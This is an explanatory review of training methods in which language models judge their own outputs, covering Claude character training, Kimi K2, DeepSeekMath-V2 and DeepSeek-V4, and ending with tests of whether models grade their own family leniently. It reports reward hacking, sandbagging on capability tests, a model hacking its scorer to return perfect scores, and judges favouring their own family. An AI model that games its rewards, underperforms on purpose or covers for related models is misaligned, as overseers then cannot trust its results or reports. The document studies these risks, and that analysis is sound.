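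The newsletter Big Technology instead reports that Anthropic asks people to write both the messages and the ideal responses. Anthropic may have used both methods at different times, or the journalist may have misunderstood. Anthropic's own post is the more direct source for Claude 3.

Anthropic gives no measurements. It says that many people found Claude 3 more engaging to talk to and that character training may be part of the reason.

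Later sources add little about the reward. *An Introduction to Character Training*, another part of Lambert's lecture material, recounts how Claude models began describing a "soul document" in late 2025, before Anthropic confirmed that the document existed. *Character training induces motivation clarification*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that outsiders don't know the exact details of Anthropic's character training "then or now".

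### Open versions of character training

The closest public substitute is *Open Character Training* (2025), which trained three open models to adopt 11 personas, including a humorous one, a caring one and a malevolent one. It compared this training with two ways of giving a model a personality that take fewer resources: a system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the conversation, and activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal signals while it runs.

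The trained personas held up better than either alternative under adversarial prompts meant to break them, and the researchers also found the text more coherent and realistic. This kind of consistency is stable behavior under pressure. It doesn't show whether the model would approve of its own answers.

It also provides little evidence about self-ranking, because no model in this pipeline ranks anything. Lambert, one of the researchers, explains the first stage in his newsletter, Interconnects. GLM-4.5-Air reads the description of the persona and writes a response in character, while the model in training writes its own response without seeing the description. DPO then trains that model to prefer GLM-4.5-Air's response. This preference is fixed in advance, so the method needs neither a judge nor a reward model. GLM-4.5-Air is an outside signal that Anthropic's version doesn't have.

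A second stage trains the model on synthetic text in which it reflects on its own character. *Character training side effects* found that some stages instil the traits more effectively than others.

The open versions therefore support the idea that training on written traits can give a model a durable character. To learn whether the model's own rankings help, a researcher would have to run the same training once with those rankings and once with the fixed order of preference.

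### Kimi K2

Moonshot went further than Anthropic by using the model's own verdicts as a reward. In *Kimi K2*, Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025) report that answer keys and program tests provide the reward for mathematics, coding and logic tasks, while K2 judges its own outputs on tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing. Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K2 calls this a "self-judging mechanism".

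Bai and colleagues first train K2 to judge answers, using a mixture of public and in-house preference data, much as URPO trains its model on ranked answers. K2 then writes several responses to a prompt and compares them in pairs using three sets of rubrics. The core rubrics express the values Moonshot wants its assistant to have, the prescriptive rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking, and Moonshot's data team writes further rubrics for particular kinds of request. Some rubrics can be mandatory, but K2 can weigh the others against its own preferences.

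The comparisons produce a ranking, and the ranking supplies the reward r(x, y) for each response. Bai and colleagues then minimise the average of

(r(x, y) − r̄(x) − τ log(π(y|x)/π_old(y|x)))²

where r̄(x) is the average reward of the sampled responses, π_old is the policy that wrote them, and τ controls how far one update can move. The loss for a response is zero when τ log(π/π_old) equals the response's reward minus the average. For example, suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and τ is 0.5. Training then tries to make the best response e¹, or 2.7, times as likely as before, leave the middle one unchanged, and cut the worst to 0.37 times its old probability.

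The term τ log(π/π_old) is the implicit reward measured against the previous policy, up to a constant. Each update therefore trains K2's implicit reward to match its verdicts as judge, which Zhou and colleagues call self-consistency. K2 may be more self-consistent than most models, although Bai and colleagues don't measure this. The loss doesn't depend on whether a verdict is good, so if K2 ranks the worst response first, training makes that response 2.7 times as likely.

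#### Keeping the judge grounded

Moonshot keeps training K2 to judge answers during reinforcement learning, using the model's latest attempts at problems with checkable answers. If K2 solves an equation correctly in five of eight attempts, the answer key shows which five the judge should prefer. Moonshot expects this training to improve K2's judgment of essays and stories too.

That transfer is the weakest part of the argument. An answer key can teach a judge to spot a wrong sum, but it contains no information about whether a poem is good. Bai and colleagues do not report testing K2's judging before and after these updates.

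Moonshot also still uses separate judges. It trains a sentence-level reward model for faithfulness that detects factual claims unsupported by the context. For instructions that a program can't check, a language model judges whether K2 complied, and an extra check looks for responses that falsely claim to have followed the instruction. In the safety training, one model writes attacks, K2 responds and a judge model decides whether the attack worked. To limit drift, Moonshot sets a maximum length for each kind of task and penalizes longer responses, which makes it harder for K2 to win its own comparisons by writing more. It also keeps a set of hand-picked examples in the training mix so that K2 doesn't forget them.

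#### What K2's results can support

Of the seven models tested, K2 did best on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, where self-judging should matter most. It won 85.0% of comparisons, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 72.8% and Claude Opus 4 at 68.5%. On the hard prompts, K2 won 54.5%, behind Claude Opus 4 at 59.7%.

The gap on creative writing is large, but these models differ in their data, size and training, so we can't attribute it to self-judging. Arena-Hard also uses a language model to pick the winning answers. K2 learned to write text that a language model ranks highly, which may be a separate skill and may carry over to other judges, as in Zhou's experiments. A more informative test would train the same starting model twice, once with self-judging and once against a fixed reward model trained on the same preference data, and have people compare the stories.

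Bai and colleagues also say that the process keeps K2's responses "coherent with its core identity". They offer no measurement of this, and the claim about internal consistency in URPO is also unmeasured.

### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek trained a model to write mathematical proofs and found a different use for its verdicts on its own work. An answer key doesn't help in grading proofs, because a proof has no final number to check and a right answer can follow from wrong reasoning. The starting model often rated its own proofs correct when another judge could easily find mistakes in them.

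They didn't let the model's own score set its reward. They rewarded it for predicting the score that a separate judge would give.

#### Training the judge and checking its reasons

Shao and colleagues call this judge a verifier. It reads a proof, lists the issues it finds and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a proof with a fatal flaw. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote candidate proofs for 17,503 competition questions collected online, and mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs.

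The verifier's reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the mathematicians' score for a proof and s′ is the verifier's. For a complete proof, which the mathematicians score 1, the verifier earns 0.5 if it gives a score of 0.5 and nothing if it gives 0. Because the reward depends only on the scores, a verifier that correctly gives a flawed proof 0 earns the full reward even if the error it describes doesn't exist.

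To discourage the verifier from inventing errors, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians score its analyses as well, and trained a meta-verifier on those scores to check whether the alleged errors are real. They then multiplied the verifier's old reward by the meta-verifier's score, so an invented error can reduce the reward to zero. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while it scored proofs as accurately as before. However, the meta-verifier supplied that quality score, and the verifier had been trained to raise it. Some of the improvement may therefore be the kind of persuasion that Zhou measured.

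#### The writer's reward

The model that writes proofs also has to add an assessment of its own proof, in the verifier's format. Let s be the verifier's score for the proof, s′ the writer's own score and m the meta-verifier's score for the writer's assessment. If the response has the right format, the reward is

0.76 s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

The table gives the reward when the assessment is otherwise well argued, so that m = 1:

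| Verifier's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A writer that gives its own bad proof the top score gains nothing, unlike the self-graded models in Africa and Ting's experiment. If it admits the proof is wrong, it still earns 0.24.

The weights also give the writer no incentive to submit a bad proof and collect 0.24 for admitting that it is bad. Suppose the verifier will give the proof either 1 or 0, with probability p of giving 1. If p is below 0.5, the writer does best by giving itself 0, and its average reward is 0.76p + 0.24(1 − p) = 0.24 + 0.52p. A deliberately worthless proof therefore gets 0.24, while an attempt with a 10% chance of success averages 0.29, and the average keeps rising with p.

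The accuracy reward doesn't encourage the writer to express doubt, though. If a proof has a 60% chance of passing, the writer expects 0.6 of the full accuracy reward for claiming a score of 1, 0.5 for claiming 0.5 and 0.4 for claiming 0. Its best choice is therefore to claim full marks for any proof that is more likely than not to pass, although the meta-verifier may still punish overconfident reasoning.

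This reward also trains a model's answers and verdicts to agree, but unlike Li and colleagues' filter, it requires the model's verdict to match an outside verifier's. A wrong proof with an approving self-assessment therefore earns nothing if the verifier notices the error.

#### One family of models, several copies

In each round, Shao and colleagues first train the verifier to check proofs, then train the writer starting from the verifier's weights. The verifier doesn't change while the writer trains, so it acts as a fixed reward model for that round. They then merge both abilities into one set of weights, which becomes the next verifier. The final model can both write and check proofs, but it wasn't rewarded based on its own scores while it was learning to write.

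As the writer improves, its mistakes become harder to find. Song and colleagues saw the generation-verification gap close within a few rounds, and Shao and colleagues try to keep it open by using more computation for checking than a single verdict would take. For each new proof, the verifier writes many independent analyses, and the meta-verifier checks several times whether the alleged problems are real. If enough analyses with the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score. If no real problem turns up, it gets a 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to mathematicians.

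If a single analysis has a 30% chance of finding a certain mistake, eight independent analyses have a 94% chance that at least one will find it. But if the verifier can never detect a certain kind of mistake, eight analyses will miss it just as one would. The proof then receives a 1 and becomes a training example that teaches the next verifier to accept the mistake. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels entirely replaced the mathematicians' labels. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figure and don't report how the gap changed from round to round.

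#### Results checked by mathematicians

Some of the results depend on judges from the model's own family. On 91 in-house problems, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every area of mathematics, according to the verifier used to reward it in training. When the model used its own scores to pick the best of 32 attempts, the same verifier rated the chosen proofs well above the average attempt.

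The competition results are much stronger evidence, because mathematicians graded the proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the problems it solved in full had passed all 64 of its own checks, and when it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof. The search took a lot of computation, starting with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses per problem, and running for up to 16 rounds of revision.

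A model can become a good judge of its own proofs if it gets enough expert labels at the start. Shao and colleagues report no model trained without the 0.24 weight on honest self-assessment, so the weight's effect is unknown.

### DeepSeek-V4 and the end of the separate reward model

DeepSeek adopted the idea in its main models the following year. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), rule-based checks and test cases still score the tasks that are easy to verify. For the others, the policy itself evaluates responses against a rubric, replacing a reward model that output a single number. Reinforcement learning trains the policy's judging alongside its answering. This is the clearest example of a developer using one model to both answer and judge in its flagship system.

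DeepSeek claims that the scoring is "highly robust" and that the method achieves better performance with only a small set of varied human annotations. Its description of the method includes no figures for either claim and no comparison with the reward model that the method replaced. It also doesn't state the number of annotations or how the judge is rewarded. The judge's reward matters because training both roles on the same reward led to the always-yes collapse in Dash and colleagues' model. The human annotations probably supply the judge's reward, as preference rankings do in URPO, but DeepSeek doesn't confirm this.

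The models that people use get this training only indirectly. DeepSeek first trains more than ten specialist models, for example in mathematics or coding, and then trains a single student model to imitate them on text that the student writes. At each token, the loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the specialist's, and it is zero when they match. If the student gives one token a probability of 60% and another 40%, and the specialist gives them 90% and 10%, the loss is 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1) = 0.31.

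At this stage, the student therefore learns from another model's probabilities, not its own verdicts. DeepSeek doesn't report measuring whether the student keeps any consistency between answering and judging that a specialist gained. URPO, by contrast, trains on every kind of task in one run. DeepSeek says it replaced its mixed reinforcement learning stage with this imitation because mixed training often makes a model worse at some of its skills.

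The five methods divide the work of judging differently:

| Method | Source of the criteria | Judge | Separate reward model | Judge updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Anthropic's principles | A language model | Yes, trained on the verdicts | No |
| Claude's character training | Anthropic's list of traits | Claude | Yes, trained on the rankings | Not disclosed |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot's rubrics | K2 itself | Not for open-ended tasks, but one for faithfulness | Yes, using checkable tasks |
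| DeepSeekMath-V2 | DeepSeek's scoring rules and expert scores | A verifier from the same line of models | Yes, fixed within each round | Yes, between rounds |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek's rubrics | The policy | No, for tasks that are hard to verify | Yes |

Only DeepSeek-V4 comes close to working without a separate reward model, and it still uses human annotations. The newer methods use human effort to train the judge. Constitutional AI did not need this because it kept human labels for helpfulness and used written principles for the rest.

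### Do models grade their own family leniently?

Developers also use their models to judge transcripts when they test a new model for safety. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes the risk that Claude might grade another Claude's transcripts more favourably, on purpose or not.

To test whether Claude models score behaviour differently when told it is Claude's, Anthropic collected synthetic transcripts of a weaker model carrying out tasks. In some, the model did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. Anthropic asked each Claude model to score how safe the behaviour was, and told it that either Claude or another company's leading model had produced the transcript. For example, a model that scored the same transcript 4.2 under the Claude label and 4.0 under the other would have a bias of 0.2 points.

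Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism towards transcripts labelled as Claude's, especially when the system prompt identified it as Claude. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 favoured these transcripts by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Sonnet 4.6 fell in between, with noticeable favouritism in three of the four versions of the test. An earlier version of Mythos Preview showed less than 0.1 points of favouritism, which was not significantly different from zero.

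The test is well designed to measure the effect of the label. Every transcript came from a model that was not among those tested, and both labels went on the same kind of material, so a preference for a familiar style can't produce the difference. For the same reason, the test can't detect such a preference. A Claude model that ignores the label could still be lenient towards text that resembles its own, and Ansari and colleagues' judges favoured their own answers without any labels.

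The test also measures models as Anthropic trained them. It doesn't cover what happens when a model's verdict becomes its reward, as in Zhou's experiments.

Anthropic sometimes checks Claude's grading against another company's model. For a test of political even-handedness, Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports the same grading done by GPT-5. Claude was the stricter grader on some pairs of responses, finding them lacking in even-handedness when GPT-5 did not. Anthropic suggests that Claude puts more weight than GPT-5 does on whether the two responses are equally substantial and well presented.

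Not every reader thinks such outside checks are routine enough. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that most of the evaluators in that card come from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement might come from shared assumptions. The critique concludes that Anthropic states some of its verdicts with more confidence than its methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

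In a check described in the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 1,000 transcripts of tests for dangerous capabilities and look for signs that Mythos Preview had refused or underperformed on purpose. Researchers then read all or parts of the twenty transcripts that Sonnet had scored above a low threshold. They found one case of behaviour related to deliberate underperformance, and two in which Mythos Preview had hacked the scoring system so that it always returned perfect scores. Reading the flagged transcripts can show that Sonnet was too suspicious, but evidence that it was too lenient would be in the roughly 980 transcripts it didn't flag.
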